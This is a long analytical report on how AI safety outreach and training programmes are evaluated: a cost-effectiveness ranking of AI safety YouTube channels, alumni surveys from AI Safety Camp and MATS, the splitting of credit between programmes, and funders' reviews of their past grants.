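The rest of the gap depends on which videos count. Miles has also appeared on Computerphile, a larger YouTube channel about computing, and he estimated that his videos there added 75 to 97 million minutes, depending on whether he included the earliest ones. These videos are plausibly some of his most influential work. But he added only their minutes, and a total that includes those should also include the cost of producing the videos.

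| Reason for the higher figure | Trazzi's TikTok channel | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded viewing time replaces an estimate | 8.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Unpaid time left out of the cost | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Judgement | 10 times (quality weights) | 2.6 to 3.1 times (counting Computerphile) |

Correcting the viewing time accounts for a large part of Trazzi's gap and a small part of Miles's, but most of the increase in both cases comes from choices that a reasonable evaluator could reject. Still, the correction to Trazzi's viewing time was large and valid, and Abramovitch would have had trouble finding it without him.

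### Corrections that lowered a creator's own score

Drew Spartz runs AI Species, one of the two channels that the post named as most cost-effective. Abramovitch had guessed that people watched about 50% of each of its videos. Spartz told him that 30 to 35% was more realistic and sent him the raw data. The correction lowered the estimate of the channel's viewing time by at least 30%. Abramovitch also used the data to improve his estimates for other channels.

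For Rational Animations, Abramovitch had added up the grants he could find and allowed 10% for the ones he couldn't, which comes to about $3.5 million. The channel told him the real figure was $4,395,132, which lowered its own score by about a fifth, and it finished eighth.

Other creators also made remarks that didn't help their own case. Chana Messinger, who works on 80,000 Hours' video channel, AI in Context, agreed that nobody should predict the channel's future from its one big success, and expected later videos to do less well. Trazzi reported that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, while the ranking assumed 33% for channels that hadn't sent data.

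Spartz and Rational Animations gave Abramovitch their figures before the ranking came out. Trazzi and Miles made their main corrections afterwards, when they could see their scores. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but creators may well be more even-handed when an evaluator asks them for a number than after they have seen a disappointing result.

### The same channels under other measures

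Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, objected that short videos did poorly because of the unit chosen. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute clip. Another commenter answered that hardly anyone acts because of a single video of any length, but that a clip can lead the platform to recommend more videos on the subject.

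Dickens also suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first, and he ranked the channels in three other ways: by views per dollar, by the average of views and viewer minutes per dollar, and by the geometric mean of the two, which gives less influence to extreme values. These rankings leave out the quality weights and predate Trazzi's corrections.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Average | Geometric mean |
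|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok channel | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the TikTok channel moves by more than two places between the rankings by views and by minutes. A donor comparing ordinary YouTube channels can therefore learn something from the ranking whichever measure they prefer. Miles's low position shows how much the quality weights had raised his ranking.

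These all measure attention, though. One commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets a charity has handed out, which matters only if the nets prevent malaria. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, said his group surveys people before and after they see its material, and that an average of 22% change their minds about AI and keep their new view. He also said the view counts behind his cost-effectiveness figure were probably too high.

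### Trazzi's alternative formula

Trazzi soon proposed a different measure:

quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view × Qn × Qo

Qn is higher for content that fills a neglected gap, and Qo is higher for original content. His main example was Siliconversations, a channel missing from the ranking. One of its videos, made with a campaign group, urged viewers to email their political representatives. It got about 80,000 views and led to at least 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same group got about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails.

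Some of these changes would help Trazzi, whose TikTok channel comes first on views per dollar and who considers short clips neglected. The others would hurt him. His clips come from other people's interviews, so they score badly for originality. He also left out calls to action because they reduce a clip's reach, as he had explained in *Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Tens Of Millions*, his funding request on Manifund. The formula multiplies its terms, so a clip that prompts no action scores zero. These low scores suggest that he didn't design the formula to favor himself. He used it to recommend Siliconversations and Suzy Shepherd, who made a short film about superintelligence for under $20,000 by his estimate.

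He also worried that counting emails was short-sighted, since a career change can take years, and suggested comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose. This would be fairer to each kind of video, but donors couldn't use the results to choose between kinds.

### Why corrections can raise the average

Abramovitch told Trazzi that many creators had objected to his method, and that they generally wanted it done "in a way that would give them better numbers." He attributed this partly to human nature, but he also thought creators had probably made their content with their own assumptions in mind. The second explanation doesn't require bias, because someone who believes short clips matter will make short clips and sincerely think that a formula based on minutes measures the wrong thing.

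Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, argued that the ranking should include the chance that a show keeps growing. This would have helped Shapira's own show, which was young and ranked near the bottom. But Dickens, who had no channel in the ranking, agreed that most of the show's value lay in the chance that it would become much more popular. Abramovitch refused to count growth because every creator would argue that their own channel was going to grow. Leaving growth out protects the ranking from optimistic forecasts but puts new channels at a disadvantage.

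Even if creators correct only real mistakes, the average score can end up too high. Suppose ten channels each deserve a score of 100, but honest errors give five of them 50 and the other five 150, so the average is still 100. Four of the underrated channels complain and only one of the overrated channels does, and the evaluator changes all five scores to 100. Each correction is accurate and the average error has halved, but the average score is now 115, which is 15% too high.

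The figures for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a similar problem. Abramovitch had credited the podcast with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that 17 million was the total for the institute's whole channel, including expensive films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and that the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch agreed that he had used the whole channel's numbers, and said the institute hadn't replied to him. If the $500,000 covers only the podcast, the view count was about 17 times too high, a larger error than the one in Trazzi's viewing time.

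A rival found that mistake, so competition can lead to some of the downward corrections that channels don't make themselves, at least when rivals know the business and can see the data. But rivals have no reason to correct an error that benefits all of them, such as a comparison that makes video in general look better than advertising.

### Who had funded the channels

In Manifund's version of the post, Chen wrote that he wanted better estimates of the work Manifund funds, and that Manifund might do more in video, such as running a fellowship for creators. He introduced Abramovitch as one of Manifund's regrantors, who decide where some of its money goes. Neither version listed which of the ranked channels had received money through Manifund.

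One was Trazzi's TikTok channel, which Chen had given a small amount of money a month earlier. Chen had also helped fund Trazzi's documentary about SB-1047, a Californian AI bill. Abramovitch had declined to contribute. He wrote under the TikTok request that paying someone $100,000 a year to repost short clips showed that effective altruism's spending had got out of hand. He thought students or people in poorer countries could do the same work for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and mentioned that he was about to start a project on impact per dollar.

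One author had paid for the channel and the other had publicly criticised its cost before it received a score about nine times too low. Someone who already considers a project poor value has less reason to question a low score. But Abramovitch used estimates for every channel that didn't send its viewing time, and his errors went both ways, as with the overestimate for the Future of Life Institute. When challenged, he linked to his earlier comments, said that he and Chen had planned the ranking before Trazzi's request appeared, and denied adjusting the weights to lower Trazzi's score.

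The other financial ties don't predict what people argued either. Nanda had donated to the TikTok project and still thought 0.1 might be a fair weight for it. Spartz gave it $2,000, according to his Manifund profile, yet commented under the ranking that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than of a long one. The host of Doom Debates has described Manifund as the show's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for a project that isn't itself a charity, yet the show ranked near the bottom.

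Manifund had a clearer interest in how effective video as a whole appeared. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed supporting 20 people and named Miles and AI in Context among the examples to follow. Figures showing that good channels far outperform advertising strengthen the case for such a programme, whichever channel ranks first.

### The ranking in 2026

Abramovitch had planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to research and policy work, but by April 2026 Manifund had no such plans. Abramovitch went on to lead a new Manifund fund for animal welfare.

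He had also promised to update Miles's entry as soon as Miles replied. In November 2026, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* still listed Miles's cost as $1 million and his viewer minutes as 31.6 million. Readers who skip the comments see the original errors but miss the creators' corrections, most of which raise their own scores.

The ranking may have reached some funders. Jamie Harris commented that it would probably be a useful comparison for applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to effective altruism projects. Doom Debates still raised money despite its low position. Shapira wrote on Manifund in September 2026 that one donor had given the $50,000 the show needed to last until the end of the year.

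## How much credit can a training programme claim for its alumni?

Training programmes usually estimate their counterfactual impact by surveying alumni, so the result depends on who replies and what they give credit to. *Response bias* is the error caused by differences between people who answer a survey and those who don't.

Getting everyone to answer removes only that error. ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches machine learning to people entering AI safety, got answers from all 26 in-person participants in its summer 2026 course, who rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10 on average. One of ARENA's goals is to help people move into safety work sooner, but people can enjoy a course that doesn't do this.

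### How many people did AI Safety Camp convert?

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) tried to count the participants who became AI safety researchers and wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. Holton led the work for Arb Research, using two sources of evidence.

One survey covered participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 people answered. Four of the 24 (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Another eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who didn't answer, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

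To get around the missing answers, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. Of these, 21 had published something on AI after the camp and nothing before it, not counting work from their camp project. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

The organizers had proposed budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed 100 participants. The cost per new researcher then depends on the rate as follows:

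| Evidence | Share converted | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published after the camp but not before | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Published only after the camp, no earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Survey, assuming no non-respondent was converted | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |

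Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable rate and was 70% confident that a future camp would convert between 5% and 10%. The 1.6% figure is almost certainly too low. If the eight people Arb found are genuine converts, they make up 3.2% of the 249, before counting anyone from the other camps.

Response bias could explain the difference between 16.7% and 7.9%, and Holton thought it probably made the survey rate too high. But the difference could also be due to chance. If the true rate were 7.9%, a random group of 24 participants would include four or more converts about one time in eight.

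Looking up participants' careers avoids response bias but doesn't show what they would have done without the camp. Holton inferred that from their lack of research experience. But people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have published anyway. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation the camp didn't commission, has the same problem. Several participants said they left with ideas they were excited to work on, but the camp had selected people who were already becoming more involved.

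The cost estimates also assume that the conversion rate stays the same as the camp grows. The three camps that Arb examined had about 34 participants each, and the ninth camp had 130. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's directors, acknowledged in the comments that the estimate probably doesn't generalize to camps with other formats.

### How donors heard about the result

The day after the assessment appeared, the camp's organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, asked EA Forum readers for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024). They wrote that they were running the ninth camp without funds and needed $28,000 to hold even a minimal version of the next one. They had commissioned the assessment themselves, and they cited its preliminary finding that the camp produced a new AI safety researcher for around $12,000 to $30,000.

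That range came from Holton's summary. The full calculation had four results, from $6,000 (a $60,000 budget and a 10% conversion rate) to $60,000 (a $300,000 budget and a 5% rate). The summary gave only the middle two, which combine the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. This would make sense if a camp with more money converted more people, for instance by paying them stipends, but Holton didn't argue for that. Donors who read only the appeal couldn't have known that the highest result was twice the top of the range they saw.

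But the organizers didn't pick the most flattering number. They were seeking funding for a cheap camp, and at Holton's rates, a $60,000 camp would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per researcher. They also disclosed that they had paid for the assessment.

Commenters raised other problems with the figure. Thomas Kwa pointed out that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so donors should care about the total value of alumni's research rather than the number of researchers. Holton had avoided judging research quality because it was too difficult. Oliver Habryka had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to AI safety projects, and recommended against funding it. He thought well of the early camps but found the project leaders in a more recent one markedly weaker. If he was right, a conversion rate based on the older camps would be too high for the camp donors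 were being asked to support.

The tenth camp went ahead after the organizers raised $65,500 through Manifund. There is no way to tell how much the cost estimate contributed, because many donors had their own experience of the camp. The donor who had given €5,000 before the appeal was an alumnus who thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without the camp.

### Could a paid evaluator have criticised the camp?

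AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research $10,000 for *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb directors Leech and Misha Yagudin disclosed that they had friends in the camp's community, and Yagudin was also a co-author. The LessWrong version, which has the same title, mentions the commission at the top but not the directors' ties.

The ties went further than friendship, because Leech was part of the evidence. Holton named him as typical of the survey respondents who had called the camp pivotal. (Holton puts their number at five there, but uses four in the calculation.) Without Leech, the survey rate would be 3 in 23, or 13%. He probably wasn't among the eight people behind the 7.9% figure, since they attended online camps and his comments suggest that he went to one in person. AI Safety Camp, which paid Arb for the assessment, also lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations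 at the camp.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that people can very rarely make strong public criticisms of someone who is paying them, even when they try to be independent. The commenter would trust a firm more if it had a long record of neutral-seeming paid reports. Linsefors replied that this was a one-off job and the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. The commenter answered that people still feel indebted to whoever pays them, and that Arb would go on to deal with other clients. Holton had told a reader that Arb was interested in more work of this kind.

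Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs, and wouldn't have wanted Arb to hide a bad result. She acknowledged that outsiders couldn't know this. Ellen called the concern valid and said readers should take the assessment "with a grain of salt." According to Ellen, Leech had stood back and chosen Holton to lead because Holton had no connection to the camp.

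Holton's choices are better evidence than anyone's assurances that the estimate wasn't skewed to please the camp. Holton could have used the 20.8% or 16.7% rate, but chose one less than half as high as either. Holton also published the 1.6% figure and gave the camp no credit for benefits that were hard to measure, such as improving established researchers. When comparing the camp with other uses of money, Holton put the cost of a new researcher at about $40,000, above the range in the summary. Holton also reported having expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed.

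Other choices in the assessment made the camp look better. Holton assumed that the camp did no harm to participants or the field, and that more safety research is good. The assessment also compares the camp's cost with an average of $53,000 a year for grants to people learning AI safety, even though those people may be further along. Most evaluators in the field would probably have made similar assumptions without being paid. The payment may have had more effect on which questions Arb left out, such as whether the newest projects were any good.

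Kwa objected that the assessment was commissioned and so not independent. The alumnus who had donated €5,000 agreed that an independently commissioned assessment would be better evidence, but asked who would have commissioned it. Some people have since proposed ways to pay evaluators without tying them to the client.

### What about alumni who don't answer?

Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining, but said she regularly met alumni who told her how useful the camp had been, which convinced her that it did much more good than harm. This evidence is skewed because an organizer who works in AI safety mostly meets alumni who stayed in the field. Surveys can be skewed in the same way if alumni who left are less likely to respond, though a high response rate limits how large the bias can be.

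In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 answers, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. Based on the survey alone, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the about 85 people who didn't answer were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely.

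The definition of success matters about as much as the missing answers. Independent researchers account for 29 percentage points of the 78%, and some of them may have been between jobs. If only jobs and internships count, the share is 49% of respondents and could be anywhere from 23% to 77% of all alumni.

Later figures suggest that response bias was small. MATS said in 2024 that it was also looking up where each of its alumni worked. In a 2025 call for applications, it reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If that figure came from public career records and also holds for the first four programmes, about 82% of the people who didn't answer in 2024 were in the field, a slightly higher share than among those who did.

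MATS's survey in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 answers, from roughly a quarter of the 450 or so people MATS had trained by then. MATS (2026) treats these answers as an upper bound in an analysis with no named author, which it produced from its own records to plan how to select fellows for autumn 2026. The warning therefore comes from the programme itself, in a document where overstating its success would have been of little use.

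MATS also keeps a record of alumni publications, so it's possible to check how unusual the respondents were. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the recorded figures by cohort, and the survey analysis gives the share of respondents who reported a publication. Combining the cohorts that appear in both gives this comparison:

| Cohorts | Survey respondents with a publication | All recorded alumni with a publication |
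|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 6.1 | 27 of 33 (82%) | 90 of 126 (71%) |
| 7.0 to 8.1 | 34 of 63 (54%) | 113 of 169 (67%) |

Respondents from the older cohorts had published somewhat more than alumni in general, as one would expect if successful people are more likely to answer, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents from the newer cohorts had published less, probably because MATS compiled the alumni record several months after the survey, so respondents had had less time to publish when they answered. MATS also counted a blank answer as no publication. On this measure, respondents don't look much more successful than other alumni. They could still be more grateful to MATS, which publication records don't measure.

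MATS has published some unfavourable results about its own programme. In a review of the extension of an early 2024 programme, it reported that 17% of fellows hadn't found employment by December. Most fellows had aimed to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear cases of any of them doing so.

One correction to the 2024 survey did make the programme look better. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful and which many people in AI safety consider harmful. It lowered the figure to 1.4% after removing two people who hadn't finished the programme in time and two who had answered late. But it explained the change and also gave the figure with the late answers included, 4.1%.

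### Can alumni tell what made the difference?

Even if every alumnus replied, a programme would still need to know how many had entered the field because of it. MATS asked alumni in 2024 how it had affected their publications, and 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means a 70% chance, MATS can claim between 23% of the publications (if all of these alumni meant "possibly") and 55% (if they all meant "probably").

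Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in response to Arb's assessment that much of the programme's value comes from speeding up people who might have entered AI safety anyway. If someone enters the field because of a fellowship and stays ten years, the programme can claim credit for ten years of research, but only for about half a year if that person would have arrived six months later without it. Both cases add one to a count of alumni working in AI safety. In the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

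Alumni may also be right about how a programme helped them but overstate what it did for the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, the most common answer, but 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. A reference can get an alumnus a job that another capable applicant would otherwise have taken. The alumnus can truthfully credit MATS with getting them the job, but the field gains only the difference between the two applicants' work.

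MATS could estimate its effect by comparing applicants it accepted with those it put on a waiting list, instead of asking alumni what they would have done without the programme. For its summer 2026 programme, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the waiting list. The two groups should be fairly similar, since MATS found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. If 70% of both groups would have entered AI safety without the programme, a follow-up could reliably detect an effect of about 20 percentage points, but not smaller ones. People who later got a place from the waiting list would also complicate the comparison.

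### Coefficient Giving's survey of influences

Coefficient Giving, a major funder of these programmes, asked people already in the field, or likely to enter it, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without showing them a list of options. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of the team that makes the grants, reports results from 2023. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 82 of 329 people, followed by the careers service 80,000 Hours, with 66. MATS, which had only begun in late 2021, was named by six.

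The post gives several reasons for caution. The team found its respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that run such programmes. Respondents may have thought of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving because they knew who was asking. The team says it tries to correct for these effects when it uses the data. The results are also old, and mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

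The survey also reached only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. It left out participants who went into something else, so it can't show how often a programme changes careers. The 82 people who named a university group could have come from groups with 500 members in total or 5,000, and the groups would look ten times as effective if the total were 500. The missing total matters because the post uses the survey to argue that more people should do this kind of work.

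An earlier survey by the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, dealt with response bias much better. In 2020, Open Philanthropy offered 242 people $200 each to complete a questionnaire that took two or three hours, and 217 did. With a 90% response rate, the missing answers can't change any percentage by more than about ten points. Bias could still come from the choice of people to invite, because advisers recommended them and some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

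Respondents named 867 top influences, including "inherent altruism" and "my mom", and 62% of the answers were not specific people, organizations, publications or meeting places of the kind the survey tracked. Open Philanthropy also warned readers that they should perhaps mostly ignore its own high ranking, because it had run the survey, could see who had said what, and couldn't tell whether respondents were crediting it for programmes it had only funded. OpenAI did well in some of the results because its employees tended to say that it had increased their impact, and the advisers had given many of those employees a high weight.

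### How can several programmes claim the same researcher?

When someone names four influences on their career, that career can be reported as a success four times. If all 329 respondents in 2023 had named the maximum of four influences, and each influence had been credited in full, the 329 careers would have been counted as 1,316.

Most people in the field have passed through more than one programme. A commenter on Arb's assessment described starting in alignment through AI Safety Camp, then taking an online course, attending MATS twice and living on a research grant. Ellen added his story to the camp's records. One of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 had moved in the other direction and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp.

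Marius Hobbhahn's career has supported even more claims. He attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS before founding Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The camp's list of what its alumni went on to do includes two founders and four jobs at Apollo. In its summer 2026 call for applications, MATS named Apollo first among the startups its alumni had co-founded and quoted Hobbhahn saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He repeats this in Coefficient Giving's post, but also credits personal grants, people who encouraged him, and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital.

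All of these claims could be true. Suppose a researcher needs both a camp and a fellowship to enter the field, and then does ten years of research. Removing either programme would lose all ten years, so each has a counterfactual impact of ten years. That makes twenty in total, although the field gained only ten. But if either programme alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero even though the two together produced a researcher.

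Kidd mentioned one way of dividing the credit, the *Shapley value*. It averages what each programme adds over every order in which the programmes could have come. The shares always add up to the real total, as these invented cases show:

| How the programmes work | Counterfactual impact of camp | Counterfactual impact of fellowship | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 10 years | 10 years | 5 and 5 |
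| Either is enough | 0 years | 0 years | 5 and 5 |
| The camp alone gives 4 years, the fellowship alone gives none, both give 10 | 10 years | 6 years | 7 and 3 |

In the last case, the camp adds four years if it comes first and ten if it comes second, so its share is the average, seven years. The calculation requires knowing what would have happened with each programme alone, and alumni can only guess at that. Kidd thought dividing the credit was often too hard, and suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part of the job. Linsefors rejected this because people don't move through the programmes in a fixed order. The camp had asked Arb to handle the problem in a second report by asking alumni what had mattered.

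Open Philanthropy used a simpler method in 2020. When a respondent named two things in one answer, each got half a point, and the final scores were shares of all the answers. This prevents double counting, but an equal split is arbitrary, and a programme's share falls whenever respondents list more influences.

Double counting also understates the cost of producing a researcher. Suppose a camp spends $30,000 for each successful alumnus, a fellowship spends $60,000 and a grantmaker spends $50,000. If ten researchers each needed all three, the organizations can report thirty new researchers between them. The camp can truthfully advertise a cost of $30,000 per researcher, although each one cost the field $140,000.

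For someone deciding whether to give to the camp, $30,000 may still be the right figure. If the fellowship and the grants will be there regardless, the donor's money does determine whether someone becomes a researcher. A large funder is in a different position because it pays for several of the stages. Coefficient Giving supports university groups, 80,000 Hours and MATS, so when one person needed all three, it paid for three programmes to get one researcher.

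## How do funders judge their past grants, and what stays unpublished?

Coefficient Giving could learn more about what AI safety grants achieve than any single programme can, because it can compare reports from many organizations, including some that publish little. But a funder that reviews its past grants is also judging its own decisions, and it can choose whether to share the results.

### What does a funder gain by publishing?

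Austin Chen of Manifund thinks the large funders gain very little from publishing their analyses. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy can show their analyses to their donors in private. Chen argued that these funders will get the money either way and that publishing exposes them to criticism.

Longview's reporting fits this argument. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* describes private funds for major donors with "enhanced reporting and confidential insights". Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions an annual report with a top-level overview for these donors, who individually have little leverage to get more detail.

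A funder that has to persuade strangers has more reason to publish reviews of its past grants. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looked back at Manifund grants in 2025. Manifund had just announced its new regrantors, so the review was partly an advertisement for the programme, but it included some grants that hadn't been good fits.

Grantees can also report on their own results. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, from Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a grants programme, goes through the programme's grants one by one and includes accounts from the grantees. One team received money to write software that checks the designs of drug trials. It produced the software and a paper, then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. The entry for another grant raises the question of whether the outcome counts as a success of the grant.

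Publishing reviews of past grants can improve a funder's later decisions if outsiders correct its mistakes. But much of the benefit goes to other funders, who learn which grants fail without having paid for them. Meanwhile, the funder that publishes has to spend staff time writing the review, risks resentment from grantees, and gives critics a chance to single out its worst grant.

### Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

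The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to early-stage projects, increasingly in AI safety. Sempere tried to find out what came of the grants from two of its rounds, at least two years after they were paid (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who was looking into more evaluation of effective altruism projects. Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

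| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Together with the six that had very little information, that leaves 11 of the 28 grants, and 48% of the money, without a verdict. The share of grants that did at least as well as expected could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 79%. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%. In the table, 48% of the grants, accounting for about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected.

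The missing verdicts don't mean the grants failed. Sempere searched only Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and at first he took a lack of results as a bad sign. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two assessments in detail. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 for his videos, and average views per video had since grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. According to its organizer, the centre had survived, moved online and become financially independent. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

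He did not publish the other verdicts, but he shared them with some of the fund's managers. He thought that most grantees had probably taken a reasonable risk, and that a bad public review could hurt them or lead others to treat them poorly. His judgements were also speculative, and a wrong one might do the grantee a lot of damage. At least one grantee replied that he was welcome to publish theirs.

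The fund's managers seemed open to scrutiny. The executive director of EA Funds, which ran the fund, encouraged more reviews and suggested paying $2,000 for any that received more than 120 points from EA Forum readers, whatever it concluded. The director wanted to avoid rewarding people for telling the managers what they wanted to hear. Relying on readers' votes would have introduced a different bias, since forum users share many of the managers' beliefs.

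Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wouldn't have been a fully independent reviewer, because it supported EA Funds and the fund's chair later joined its staff while still chairing the fund. When the two organizations decided to separate more clearly, EA Funds announced that the chair would step down.

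### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the fund gave $100,000 to a company, Lone Pine Games, for a game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, an EA Forum user searched for the game and found no trace of it. The user had chosen this grant because it went to a company rather than an individual, and wrote that many others were worse.

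The manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. The manager said that the fund had made it when money was unusually plentiful, and that most early-stage ventures end this way. Another manager believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. Grantees send the fund progress reports every six months, so the managers had evidence that the critic lacked. One manager asked for the critic's list of other bad grants to compare it with these reports.

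People would have disagreed about the game's value even if it had come out. A member of the fund's staff pointed to an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. Another commenter knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the paperclip game, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000.

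The critic wanted a thorough review of past grants, and the fund's managers said they did too. One wrote, "We commissioned some work in this space but were unhappy with the results," and added that finding a better approach should be a priority for the next half-year. "Unhappy with the results" could mean that the reviewers did poor work or that they reached unwelcome conclusions. If the work was poor, withholding it may have protected donors from a misleading number. A sentence explaining what was wrong with the work would have helped readers tell which the manager meant.

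### Can a few successes justify many failures?

The managers' main defence is *hits-based giving*, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. *Our grantmaking process*, from the ARM Fund, which some of the same people run, compares this to venture capital. A success rate can't show whether the approach works. Sempere was disappointed by the success rate he found, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another pointed out that 99% of the impact could have come from a single grant.

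A sample of 23 grants is also too small to reliably include rare successes. If one grant in a hundred is a huge success, a random 23 would include none of them 79% of the time. The fund's full record of more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million, would be large enough. At the same rate, about eight of those grants should be huge successes. If those eight had to justify all the spending, each would need to be worth about $4.4 million, or roughly 100 times the size of the average grant.

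This makes the defence easier to test, because outsiders would have to examine only eight grants instead of 820. The fund could name its eight best, and outsiders could investigate whether a well-informed donor would have paid $4.4 million for what the fund's money added to each. Miles's videos would be an obvious candidate, because the managers say they were the first to fund them. The reviewers would still have to check how much credit belonged to other funders.

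Managers who choose their best grants afterwards could still pass off luck as judgement. To guard against this, a commenter suggested labelling grants as long shots when the fund makes them. The managers could also record what a huge success would look like and how likely they think it is. If they give 50 grants a 10% chance each and only one succeeds, they were probably too optimistic, even if that success was valuable enough to justify funding all 50.

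Failures matter too, because a grant can do harm as well as waste money. Several people in the argument over the game thought such grants damaged effective altruism's reputation and put donors off. If so, adding up the successes and subtracting the money spent would overstate the fund's value. Critics of hits-based giving also asked how a fund could learn from mistakes if it expected most of its grants to fail. Recorded predictions would help, because they would show which failures the managers hadn't expected.

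### Coefficient Giving's view of its own record

Coefficient Giving's staff can record predictions in the write-up of a grant, such as a 70% chance that a new organization will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 2,850 of these from all its areas of work. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

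The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The exception was events that staff considered at least 90% likely. Only slightly more than half of those happened, though there were just eight such predictions. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Staff averaged 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Prieto reported that they typically spent seconds or minutes on each prediction.

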